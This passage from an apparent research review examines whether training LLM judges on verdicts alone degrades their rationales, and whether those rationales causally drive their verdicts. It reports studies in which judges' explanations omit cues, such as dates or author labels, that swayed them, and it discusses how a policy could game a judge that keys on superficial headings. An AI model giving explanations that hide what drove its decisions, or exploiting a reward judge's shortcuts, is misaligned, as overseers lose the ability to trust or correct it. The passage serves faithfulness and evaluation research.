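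In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a list of fighting moves for a video-game character, Valencia Inferno. The annotators fault answer B for getting the name of the setting wrong, for inconsistent formatting and for leaving out a section on unique abilities. Before training, the judge mentioned the missing section, which matched one of the annotators' three reasons. After verdict-only training, it scored zero. It praised A for proper formatting, consistent spelling and including all the required sections, and pointed out two language errors in B.

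The errors in B were real, however. The remark that A has all the required sections is also close to the annotators' point that B lacks one. It earned no credit, a likely result given the test's design. GPT-5 was told to "keep only problem/error-type points" when it split up the human explanations, so the human lists consist almost entirely of faults. A judge that writes "A is complete" instead of "B omits a section" makes a similar point, but it will usually not match anything on the list. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect a change in how the judge phrases its reasons rather than a loss of insight.

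The size of the decline also fits this reading better than it fits a collapse. Reasons other than single-sided praise fell by more than half, from 82% to 38% of the total, but rationale consistency on HelpSteer3-Atomic fell by only a sixth. Either some of the praise still matched, or the other reasons matched more often than before.

Even so, the trained judge's rationales are less useful. A reader can't tell from "A is complete" what B lacks, if anything. Both answers could be equally complete, so the statement supports a verdict less well than a comparison would.

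The paper's second example involves a programming tool called futurize. According to the annotators, both answers recommend options that are wrong or undocumented. After verdict-only training, the judge wrote that A used the correct option, and the paper describes this analysis as completely wrong. The judge had made the same mistake before training, but it had also expressed a correct doubt about the option in B. Its rationale therefore became less informative after training, without adding new false claims.

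### Spurious correctness before and after

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, used a stricter, all-or-nothing test. In their opening example, a user froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and gives its advice as a list. The other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that the answer "utilizes a bulleted list format", while the reason given in the reference is the answer's empathy.

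For each pair, a grading model reads the reference rationale, extracts the decisive reasons and checks whether the judge named them. Write $m=1$ if it did and $m=0$ if it didn't. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check:

$$\text{spurious correctness}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat l_i=l_i \text{ and } m_i=0]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat l_i=l_i]}$$

Unlike rationale consistency, this measure excludes wrong verdicts and gives no partial credit. Lai and colleagues also report a fidelity score, the share of *all* pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the decisive reasons right.

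They trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on preference pairs from several sources, including HelpSteer3. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO, with a reward based only on the verdict. The table shows percentages before and after this training.

| Judge | Test set | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
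| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| 8B | RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| 8B | PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B | RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
| 14B | PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |

The 14B judge's rationales got worse on all three test sets. On HelpSteer3, its accuracy rose by 1.4 points, but the share of pairs where it gave the correct verdict and the decisive reasons fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The share where it gave the correct verdict without those reasons rose from 29.6% to 35.4%.

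Spurious correctness can rise without any rationale getting worse if training adds correct verdicts on difficult pairs where the judge can't explain its choice. This effect is too small to explain the 14B judge's increase. If the extra 1.4 points of accuracy on HelpSteer3 had all come from verdicts without the decisive reasons, and nothing else had changed, spurious correctness would have risen to about 41%, but it rose to 46.9%. The fidelity score avoids this problem because it counts all pairs, and it fell on every test set.

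The results for the 8B judge are much less worrying. Its spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose by one or two points elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, more than half of its 6.5-point gain in accuracy came from correct verdicts that also gave the decisive reasons. HelpSteer3's test set has about 2,000 pairs, so a one-point difference is within sampling error, but the 14B judge's seven-point rise is not. Lai and colleagues conclude that rewarding verdicts alone encourages superficial heuristics, but only their 14B results give this much support.

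It isn't clear why the two sizes differ. The 8B judge had more to gain on RewardBench 2, and its training may have rewarded finding errors it had missed before. The 14B judge was almost as accurate there before training as after, so training may mostly have changed how it explained verdicts it could already reach. The difference could also be chance, since only one judge of each size was trained.

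The 14B results are also some evidence against the expectation that rationales would get worse mainly on matters of taste. Spurious correctness rose by about the same amount on RewardBench 2 (8.9 points) and on the human votes of PPE-Preference (8.8 points). Wang and colleagues found a larger fall in creative writing, which fits the expectation better, but creative writing was also new to their judge.

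### Who wrote the references?

In *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, graded the judges against them and took part as one of the judges. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three test sets:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
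| Reward Reasoning Model (32B) | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro may give the best reasons, but its lead isn't reliable evidence of this because it also wrote the references. A model judging a pair tends to cite the same points as when it writes a reference for that pair, so Gemini 3 Pro has an advantage that no other judge has.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini worked from the comments of three annotators and was told to treat their findings as fact. The other two test sets have no human explanations, so the researchers gave Gemini the label and asked it to explain why the preferred answer was better. If it found no material difference, it was to justify the label by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting. The references for these two sets are therefore post hoc justifications. When Gemini judged PPE-Preference without seeing the labels, it agreed with only 62.7% of them, so on more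 than a third of the pairs it had to defend a choice it wouldn't have made itself.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning may justify the same preference. But strong models show very little spurious correctness, which suggests to them that the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective. This argument is circular for Gemini's own score. GPT-5's low score is better evidence because GPT-5 was developed by OpenAI, not Google. But capable models could share ways of explaining preferences that people don't, and GPT-5 recovered only about 36% of the annotators' reasons on HelpSteer3-Atomic.

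People checked the grading by repeating Gemini's task on 53 correct verdicts by the untrained 14B model, and Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs (F1 score 0.90). This shows that Gemini can identify whether a rationale contains the reasons in a reference. The check didn't test whether the references were right, and it included no rationales from trained judges.

The overlap matters much less when comparing each judge before and after training. The same grader scored both versions against the same references, so a general preference for Gemini's style of explanation would lower both scores. That preference could create a false decline only if training moved the judge's style further from Gemini's without making its reasons worse.

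### What agreement with a reference leaves out

Strong models recover at most about 40% of the annotators' reasons, yet on HelpSteer3 some of them name the decisive reasons in nearly 90% of their correct verdicts. The first measure, rationale consistency, counts every reason the annotators mentioned, including minor ones, while the second counts only the decisive ones. A rationale consistency of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are wrong.

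Neither measure tests soundness directly. Wang and colleagues' scheme would probably class the false remark about Aldrin in the Apollo 11 example as evidence-grounded, and none of their seven flaws covers a precise but false statement. The remark wouldn't match the human list, but neither would a true remark that the annotators hadn't thought of. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shift towards vague and one-sided reasons than for a rise in false ones.

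The two measures also don't test whether a judge's stated reasons cause its verdict. A justification made up after the verdict would score perfectly on both if it listed exactly the faults the annotators found, and a judge whose reasons became vaguer could still rely on them as much as before.

### Later experiments

Two papers from October 2026 come close to repeating the comparison, but neither repeats it exactly. Li and colleagues trained Google's Gemma3-12B with and without a reward for covering the key points in its critiques. GPT-5.5 then compared Gemma's critiques with those of human annotators. Without the reward, 25.8% of correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques, compared with 17.1% when the reward was used. On pairs that every judge in the comparison got right, agreement with the human critiques was also lower without the reward, at 15.0 points rather than 19.4. Using only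 these pairs avoids the problem that training changes which verdicts are correct.

However, the judge without the reward wasn't trained on verdicts alone, because when all its verdicts on a pair were wrong, it could try again with a list of the points its critique had missed. The comparison also includes only the two trained judges, not the model they started from. It therefore shows that a reward for content makes critiques more like the annotators', but not that training without one makes them less like the annotators' than they were before.

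Sun and colleagues do report a starting score, and their judge improved on it. Their method trains judges on selected examples and on pairs of better and worse judgments. In one version, they left out the pairs in which both judgments had the correct verdict and only the quality of the reasons differed. Agreement with the human reasons on HelpSteer3-Atomic still rose from 0.206 to 0.221, and including those pairs raised it further, to 0.262. But the version without them still had some supervision of the reasons, because quality influenced which of the remaining examples they selected. These scores take the order of the reasons into account, so they aren't comparable with the percentages above.

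Sun and colleagues also counted the same seven flaws and found one-sided praise in just 3.6% of reasons before training, against 17.8% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The prompt may account for much of the difference. Sun and colleagues ask for an observation about each answer under every criterion, which leaves little room to praise one answer and ignore the other. If the format can prevent this much one-sided praise, verdict-only training might not increase it as sharply with every prompt.

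A result from a related task points the other way from the February papers. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) trained a model that reasons about how persuasive images are, and rewarded only its final answers. After training, its answers agreed with its stated reasons about two percentage points more often. This measures whether a rationale implies its conclusion, not whether it gives the reasons people would give. A judge could improve on this measure and still offer worse reasons, for instance by learning to follow a vague compliment with the verdict it suggests.

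All the trained judges in these preference experiments are fairly small, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and start from models released in 2025 or earlier. The October papers use newer models such as GPT-5.5 only to grade or to prepare training data, so extrapolating to the strongest judges of 2026 is risky. It is unclear whether the problem shrinks with scale. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, more capable models generally show less spurious correctness, but among the judges they trained, the larger one deteriorated. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. The thinking versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the versions that answer directly, while the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on all three test sets.

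## Does the reasoning carry the verdict, and does that change during training?

To learn whether a judge's verdicts depend on the reasons it gives, researchers have to alter the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. Agreement with the annotators' reasons doesn't show this. Experiments show that judges' explanations often omit something that changed the verdict, and suggest that writing a critique first can make the verdict worse. It isn't known whether verdict-only training makes verdicts depend less on the reasoning. No published study appears to have repeated these tests on a preference judge at successive stages of training.

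### Five ways to interfere

Most of the tests go back to two papers from 2023 about models that answer questions. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted a model's reasoning and checked whether the answer stayed the same. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into the prompt and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. The same methods work on judges. A judge draws its verdict $\hat l$ from the probabilities $\pi(\hat l\mid q,c)$, where $q$ is the prompt with its two answers and $c$ is the text the judge has written so far. A researcher can replace $c$ with another text $c'$ and compare the two sets of probabilities.

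The simplest replacement is a shortened version of the rationale. The researcher cuts the rationale after, say, its second sentence, adds the words that introduce a verdict, and records the judge's choice. Repeating this after every sentence shows where the final verdict first appears. Suppose a judge in the Apollo 11 example picks A before it has written anything and at every later point. Its remark about Collins then made no visible difference. But the judge may have had both a correct first impression and a good argument, either of which would have been enough to lead to A. Chance also inflates the agreement between early and final verdicts, because there are only two options. If the early verdict is already settled on 60% of pairs and is a coin toss on the rest, it will match the final verdict 80% of the time.

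In a corruption test, the researcher makes part of the judge's reasoning false while keeping its length the same. For example, the researcher changes "B wrongly puts Collins on the Moon" to "B correctly leaves Collins in orbit" and lets the judge continue. If the verdict changes from A to B, it depended on that sentence. If it stays at A, the judge may have ignored the sentence, relied on other reasons, or detected the mistake by rechecking the answers.

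It also matters which part of the reasoning the researcher corrupts. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that when models with 3 to 32 billion parameters read reasoning that ended with a line such as "The answer is X", that line largely decided their answer. Similarly, if a judge's rationale ends with "Overall, A is better" and the researcher corrupts only the argument before that line, the verdict may hardly change, even if the judge needed the argument to write the line. The paper recommends corrupting each position separately, recording how the reasoning ends, and measuring how well the model does from the question alone. It doesn't conclude that the models had settled on their answers early while they were writing.

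Substitution goes further and gives the judge a case for the other answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, adds contrary reasoning and lets the model continue from there. Write $o$ for the original output and $o'$ for the output after the intervention. The model counts as faithful on a question if

$$\chi(o)=1,\qquad \chi(o')=1,\qquad \kappa(o,o')=1$$

The function $\chi$ is 1 when the reasoning and the answer take the same side, and $\kappa$ is 1 when the intervention changes the side taken by either the later reasoning or the answer. Suppose a judge chose A, received a rationale for B, then argued for B but still chose A. The rationale changed the judge's reasoning, so $\kappa$ is 1, but the judge fails the test because its final answer contradicts that reasoning, so $\chi$ is 0.

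A flip shows that a judge will follow a rationale it is given, but the judge's own rationale may still omit what mattered. For example, a judge might favour whichever answer comes first, write a paragraph praising that answer, and base its verdict on the paragraph. Substituting a paragraph praising the other answer would flip the verdict, so the verdict depends on the rationale, even though the rationale never mentions position. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), notes that in general reasoning can strongly influence an answer without being faithful, and the reverse.

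A simple test is to remove the reasoning, ask for only a verdict, and see whether the verdicts change. The comparison has to go pair by pair rather than rely on average accuracy, because two sets of verdicts that are each right 75% of the time can disagree on half of all pairs. Removing the reasoning can also change the model's behavior in other ways. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a model that reads a conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. In cases that called for silence, Qwen3-8B spoke up 23% of the time with reasoning and 99% of the time without it. In the second case it was hardly responding to the conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the reasoning had contributed. Mendi and Bent therefore also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of having some text there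 at all.

Turpin and colleagues' test adds something irrelevant to the prompt, such as a note that an expert wrote answer B, and leaves the reasoning alone. If moving the note to answer A changes the verdict, and the rationale never mentions the note, then the rationale has omitted a cause. The verdict could still depend on the rationale, since the note may have led the judge to read B more generously, write a favourable rationale and pick B because of that rationale. If the note has no effect, the judge may be following some other cue that nobody tested.

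### Causes that judges don't mention

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the cue test on six judges, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. One version of each prompt included a note dating the first text to 2025 and the second to 1950, and the other version reversed the dates. The shift in the table is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the first text.

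| Judge | Shift, creative writing | Explanations that mention the date, creative writing | The same, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 0% |

All six judges preferred the text with the recent date. On factual questions, the dates moved Gemma by 37 points and Qwen by 32, about as much as in creative writing. Both judges often mentioned the dates when judging factual questions but almost never did when judging creative writing. A reader who had learned to trust Qwen's explanations on factual questions would have been misled about its creative writing verdicts.

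The percentages include explanations for verdicts that the dates didn't change, so even a judge that always disclosed the dates' influence wouldn't score 100%. That can't explain the result for Claude 3 Haiku, which never mentioned a cue that shifted its verdicts by 71 points.

Labels describing an answer's author had smaller effects. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reported that, in an earlier version of the experiment, GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source. When the labels were swapped, it picked the first answer 44% of the time. Neither of the two judges in that experiment mentioned a label in any explanation.

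In both papers, however, the judge fills in a short form with the chosen answer first and the reason second, so the reason can't have caused the choice. These experiments are good evidence that reasons written after a verdict leave out some of its causes. They don't test reasons written before the verdict, which is the order that judges trained by reinforcement learning usually follow.

### Labels, placebos and evidence first

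Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared several kinds of label and tried a protocol that makes the judge collect evidence before it can state a preference. Their judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, each pair consisted of two paraphrases of one summary, both by the same language model, so neither deserved to win. Each judge saw the pairs under five conditions:

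- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: one summary carries the label of a language model and the other that of a traditional summarising program.
- Flip: the same labels, exchanged.
- Placebo: official-looking badges that convey no information.
- Reveal-after: the judge decides under flipped labels, then sees the true ones and may revise its verdict.

(For the paraphrase pairs, "truth" and "flip" are only two arrangements of the labels, since a language model had written both summaries.)

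Tapwal and colleagues measured how much of the change in verdicts, relative to the blind condition, went in the direction the label favoured:

$$\text{label share}=\frac{\Delta^{+}_{\text{favoured}}}{\Delta^{+}_{\text{favoured}}+\Delta^{+}_{\text{other}}+\Delta^{+}_{\text{tie}}}$$

Each $\Delta^{+}$ is the increase in the probability of one outcome, or zero if that outcome became less likely. The measure is a share, so it can be 1.00 even when very few verdicts changed.

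The paper compares three protocols. The plain judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. The criteria judge has to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the evidence-first protocol, which the paper calls Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each summary under each criterion, quoting supporting passages, and must not give a verdict yet. The notes are then locked, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. Finally, the scores are added up to produce the verdict, with a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

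| Result across the five judges | Plain | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties declared in the blind condition | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Label share, truth | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.00–0.77 |
| Label share, flip | about 0 | from low to about 1.00 | mostly near 0 |
| Verdicts revised after the true labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Verdicts gained by padding one summary with redundant text | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

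Any label may have made the plain judges lean towards the same summary, which is a simpler explanation of their results than that they believed the labels. It would produce a label share of 1 in one arrangement and 0 in the other, as observed. It also fits the label share of about 1.00 that placebo badges had for three of the five plain judges. If the judges had believed the labels, they would have followed flipped labels as readily as true ones, but they barely moved towards the summary that the flipped labels favoured. The paper's general conclusion, that judges often rationalise when their labels change, is stronger than these results allow.

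The revisions after the true labels appeared are more striking, since the plain judges changed at least three quarters of their verdicts. But small models may change their verdicts simply because they are asked twice, particularly about two summaries of equal quality, and none of the five conditions tests this by having a judge reconsider without new information.

The paper also reports that explanations changed greatly when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taken literally, the formula implies that a program comparing the explanations' meanings scored them as nearly opposite. That is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict, so this figure is weak evidence.

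The evidence-first protocol did best on every row except the one for flipped labels, where the plain judges' label share was about zero and some evidence-first judges had a moderate one. Part of its advantage comes from declaring ties. If a judge calls nine in ten pairs equal, a label can change few of its verdicts, and a tie was the right answer on these pairs. We don't yet know how well the protocol protects a judge when one answer is better and a label or padding favours the other. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

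Under the protocol, the verdict follows arithmetically from the judge's scores, but it is less certain that the scores follow from the notes. The published prompt shows the judge the document, both summaries and their labels, and only an instruction tells it to score from the notes alone. The judge could still score from its impression of the summaries. Hiding them at the scoring stage would prevent this, although the judge could already have slanted its notes towards the summary it preferred.

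Judges that considered criteria without this separation were more sensitive to padding than judges given the plain prompt. The paper describes the criteria judge as reasoning before its verdict, but the printed prompt has the judge give its verdict first and then explain it. The comparison may therefore provide little evidence about reasoning that comes before the verdict.

### Judging without a rationale

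In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) took judges that normally write a rationale before their verdict and had them give the verdict alone. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair of answers to the same question in both orders. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one model wrote all six. They counted how often a judge's two verdicts on a pair contradicted each other, with and without the rationale.

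On the easy set, removing the explanation made ten of the 13 judges less consistent, though often only slightly. The results on the hard set were mixed:

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs with explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
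| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 46.7% | 34.9% |

The explanation clearly helped Qwen3 30B. It also affected DeepSeek-V3, but that judge contradicted itself less often without it. These results only partly fit Feng and colleagues' suggestion that weaker models need the explanation and the strongest can manage without it. Removing the explanation improved GPT-4o mini, which is not a leading model, and had no effect on the small Qwen3 4B, though it made the larger Qwen3 30B much worse.

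The lack of change in Gemini 2.5 Pro is hard to interpret because it is a reasoning model, and a prompt that forbids an explanation doesn't necessarily stop it from writing a thinking trace. The test may have removed only the stated rationale and left the reasoning that produced the verdict.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself. Feng and colleagues found that, across models, less consistent judges made more errors, but this doesn't show that a particular judge became more accurate when its explanation disappeared. Showing that would require comparing its verdicts from before and after the change with reliable labels.

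### Putting the critique after the verdict

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the position of the critique. Its judges did not choose between two answers but checked one answer at a time against a list of criteria, marking each criterion true or false. One version of the judge wrote a critique and then the verdict, another wrote the verdict first, and a third gave only the verdict. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, decided whether each critique supported its verdict.

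In seven of the eight combinations of two judges, two policies and two subject areas, the critique and verdict agreed more often when the critique came second. A judge that has already marked a criterion as met only has to find something to support that mark. A judge that writes the critique first may list points on both sides, or change its view halfway, and end with a verdict that the critique supports only weakly.

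So the critique and verdict agreed better when the verdict came first, even though the written critique couldn't have caused it. A high rate of agreement therefore isn't evidence that the verdict depends on the reasoning. It shows that the rationale implies the verdict, which a post hoc justification can do very well. The rise in agreement after training in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may have begun to rely more on its reasons, or it may have become better at writing reasons to suit its answers.

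Serious disagreement between the critique and the verdict is more informative. If a critique lists only faults and the judge still marks the criterion as met, something other than the critique must have determined the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies using the verdicts as rewards, and the results suggest that critiques written first do affect verdicts. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on verdicts from a 3-billion-parameter judge.

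| Order of the judge's output | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 0.371 | 0.302 |
| Verdict only | 0.398 | 0.340 |
| Verdict, then critique | 0.414 | 0.346 |

On RaR-Science, most of the improvement came from no longer writing a critique before the verdict. Adding one afterwards made little further difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique that then misleads its verdict. If they are right, the critique did affect the verdict, and the judge would have done better without it. Alternatively, changing the prompt may have altered the verdicts for some unrelated reason. The 0.016 difference on ResearchQA between the last two rows gives an idea of how much prompt wording and training noise can matter, because the critique could not have affected the verdict in either row.

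With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the order made less difference, and on some tests the critique-first version did best. That judge is a reasoning model, so it can work through a question in its trace before giving the verdict, whatever order the prompt specifies.

### What happens over training

GRPO will tend to preserve reasoning that improves verdicts. When the judge can reach the same verdict without the reasoning, a verdict-only reward does nothing to keep the verdict dependent on it. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the reasoning judge beat the non-reasoning control on reasoning questions but not on chat, so a judge would probably stop depending on its rationale for chat first.

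Researchers have tracked stated reasoning over training in models that solve problems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models hints about the right answer and checked whether those that used a hint admitted it in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers made admissions more common at first, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure. This is evidence against the view that outcome rewards make reasoning steadily less faithful. But the study measured whether models mentioned the hint, not whether their answers depended on the rest of what they wrote.

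The benchmark that substitutes reasoning, *RFEval*, gave a less encouraging result. According to *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), *RFEval* found that reinforcement-learning-style training can reduce faithfulness while accuracy holds. Both findings can be true, because a model could become more willing to mention hints and also harder to sway with a new argument.

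In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked several models through GRPO training on as few as eight problems. At intervals, a language model graded whether the reasoning given for correct answers supported them. On mathematics, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen model specialised for mathematics and half the size took 302. By then, Llama's score on a standard set of new problems had risen by 10.8 points and Qwen's by 29.7. Throughout training, Llama's correct answers were much less likely than Qwen's to come with reasoning that supported them. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers.

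They then fine-tuned the base version of the Llama model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. The model's reasoning supported its answers more often, and it took longer to reach its maximum reward and learned more that carried over to new problems. Fine-tuning on final solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. For judges, the result suggests that training runs with identical rewards could end differently depending on how the model reasoned at the start, and that a very fast rise in reward on a small set of preference pairs is suspicious.

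Rahman and colleagues call their measure faithfulness, but it has the same limitation as agreement between critique and verdict. Reasoning that fails to support a correct answer suggests that the answer came from somewhere else, but even supportive reasoning could be a justification for an answer the model reached another way. On science problems, nearly all the models scored highly, and the scores didn't indicate which models would generalise.

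One experiment, *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), did follow a generative reward model through its training. The model marks individual sentences of an answer as right or wrong and also assesses the whole answer. When the reward covered only correctness, the model became steadily worse at finding the wrong sentences, while its ability to detect wrong answers hardly changed. This suggests that the overall assessment didn't depend much on the sentence marks. But nobody changed the marks to see whether the assessment would change too, so the model may have needed only the few most important ones.

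### Telling three outcomes apart

A causal study of a trained judge would need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before, during and after training. At each checkpoint, researchers would measure the judge's accuracy with its own reasoning, its accuracy without reasoning, and how often its verdict flips when they replace its reasoning with a rationale for the other answer. The figures below are invented to show how these measurements would distinguish three outcomes.

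| Checkpoint | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Flips after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72% | 65% | 60% |
| After: reasoning abandoned | 66% | 66% | 10% |
| After: reasoning absorbed into the weights | 79% | 78% | 12% |
| After: reasoning still in use | 79% | 66% | 62% |

Before training, the reasoning adds seven points to the judge's accuracy, and when a different argument is substituted for it, the verdict usually follows the substitute. If training leads the judge to stop relying on its reasoning, it still writes rationales, but its verdicts are no more accurate than its first impressions, and substituting another argument has little effect on them.

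In the next row, the judge's verdict also depends little on its rationale, but the judge has learned to recognise good answers without writing anything down. Nothing is wrong with its verdicts, and its rationales may even be true, since the judge could detect the error about Collins immediately and then describe it. But the rationales don't produce the verdicts, so a reader can't correct the judge by correcting its argument.

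In the last row, accuracy has risen by seven points with the written reasoning but has hardly changed without it, so nearly all the improvement depends on that reasoning.

The substitution column can't distinguish abandoned reasoning from absorbed reasoning, because the verdict rarely flips in either case. Accuracy without reasoning can separate them, but only on suitable test pairs. If people prefer long answers and the judge has learned to choose them, its accuracy without reasoning will rise on ordinary preference data, and the shortcut will look like absorbed reasoning. The test should include pairs where length, tone and formatting don't predict the label. RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge resists differences in style, would be a reasonable place to start.

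Real results could also fall between the rows. A judge might score 79% with reasoning and 78% without, yet change its verdict on 60% of pairs when different reasoning is substituted. Its reasoning would be load-bearing by the definition used here, because changing the reasoning changes the verdict, even though removing it would hardly affect accuracy.

The substituted text shouldn't end by naming a winner, or the test will mainly measure whether the judge copies the last line. For a reasoning model, researchers should replace the thinking trace as well as the stated rationale. They should also test the judge with a rewritten rationale for the answer it originally chose. If that alone flips 8% of verdicts and an opposing rationale flips 60%, only the difference of 52 points is due to the change of side. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 78% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the differences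 in the table would be large enough to detect. But Mendi and Bent found that variation between training runs could account for the whole difference between two reward schemes, so researchers would need to train more than one judge per reward.

Their experiment on when to speak up is the closest existing counterpart to the table. It includes scores for one model before and after training, with and without reasoning, although the task isn't comparing answers. The measure is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to speaking up and staying silent.

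| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| After fine-tuning on decisions alone | 0.367 | 0.620 |
| After reinforcement learning for correct decisions | 0.520 | not reported |

Fine-tuning on bare decisions reversed the pattern, so that the model decided well without reasoning and did worse when it reasoned. A larger model from the same family changed similarly, scoring 0.713 without reasoning and 0.562 with it after such training. This is more extreme than absorption in the invented table, where the reasoning becomes unnecessary but does no harm. The method also differed from a judge's usual training, because the model was trained only on decisions and never generated reasoning before them.

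Reinforcement learning, during which the model did write out its reasoning, barely changed the score with reasoning. Mendi and Bent also tried a reward that added a 30% bonus for correct decisions that changed when they cut the reasoning short. The score was 0.549, within the range they observed between repeated runs. A model could exploit this bonus by leaning towards the wrong decision at first and correcting itself at the end. Without scores for the reinforcement-trained models when they don't reason, we can't tell whether they still needed their reasoning or had begun to absorb it.

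## Do poor rationales matter if the verdicts are right?

When a judge is used only to train a policy, nobody reads its rationales, so poor ones can do harm only if they come with wrong verdicts. A judge that does well on a standard test may still give wrong verdicts on the unusual answers that a policy learns to write. Judges with nearly equal label accuracy have produced very different policies, and judges trained to give better reasons have mostly produced better policies than judges trained on verdicts alone. These experiments don't establish that the better reasons caused the improvement.

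### The case for ignoring rationales

The way Lai and colleagues trained their policies makes the argument easy to state. For each prompt, the policy writes an answer, and the judge compares it with a fixed answer from another model. The policy's reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the judge prefers the policy's answer,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(An answer much longer than the fixed one also gets −1.) The judge's rationale never reaches the policy. Two judges that gave the same verdict on every pair would train the same policy, apart from chance, even if one wrote careful comparisons and the other wrote nonsense. On this view, a developer should choose the judge with the most accurate verdicts and disregard the quality of its rationales.

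The argument doesn't cover uses in which someone acts on the rationale. Li and colleagues gave judges' critiques to two other language models, which used them to revise answers. The answers improved more with critiques from the judge trained on critique content than with those from the other judges. A false critique could mislead a reviser even if the verdict was right.

The argument holds for training a policy, but only if the verdicts are the same on *every* pair. A test such as HelpSteer3 measures verdicts on answers that existed before training began, and the policy's answers become less like those as it trains. o3-mini, for instance, cited the heading "Under 100 Characters" without counting the characters. If a judge's verdicts really depended on such headings, a policy could learn to put one above advertisements of any length. The judge would then be wrong about the answers the policy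 wrote most often, while its score on the original test stayed the same. A judge whose verdict depended on an actual count of the characters wouldn't have this weakness.

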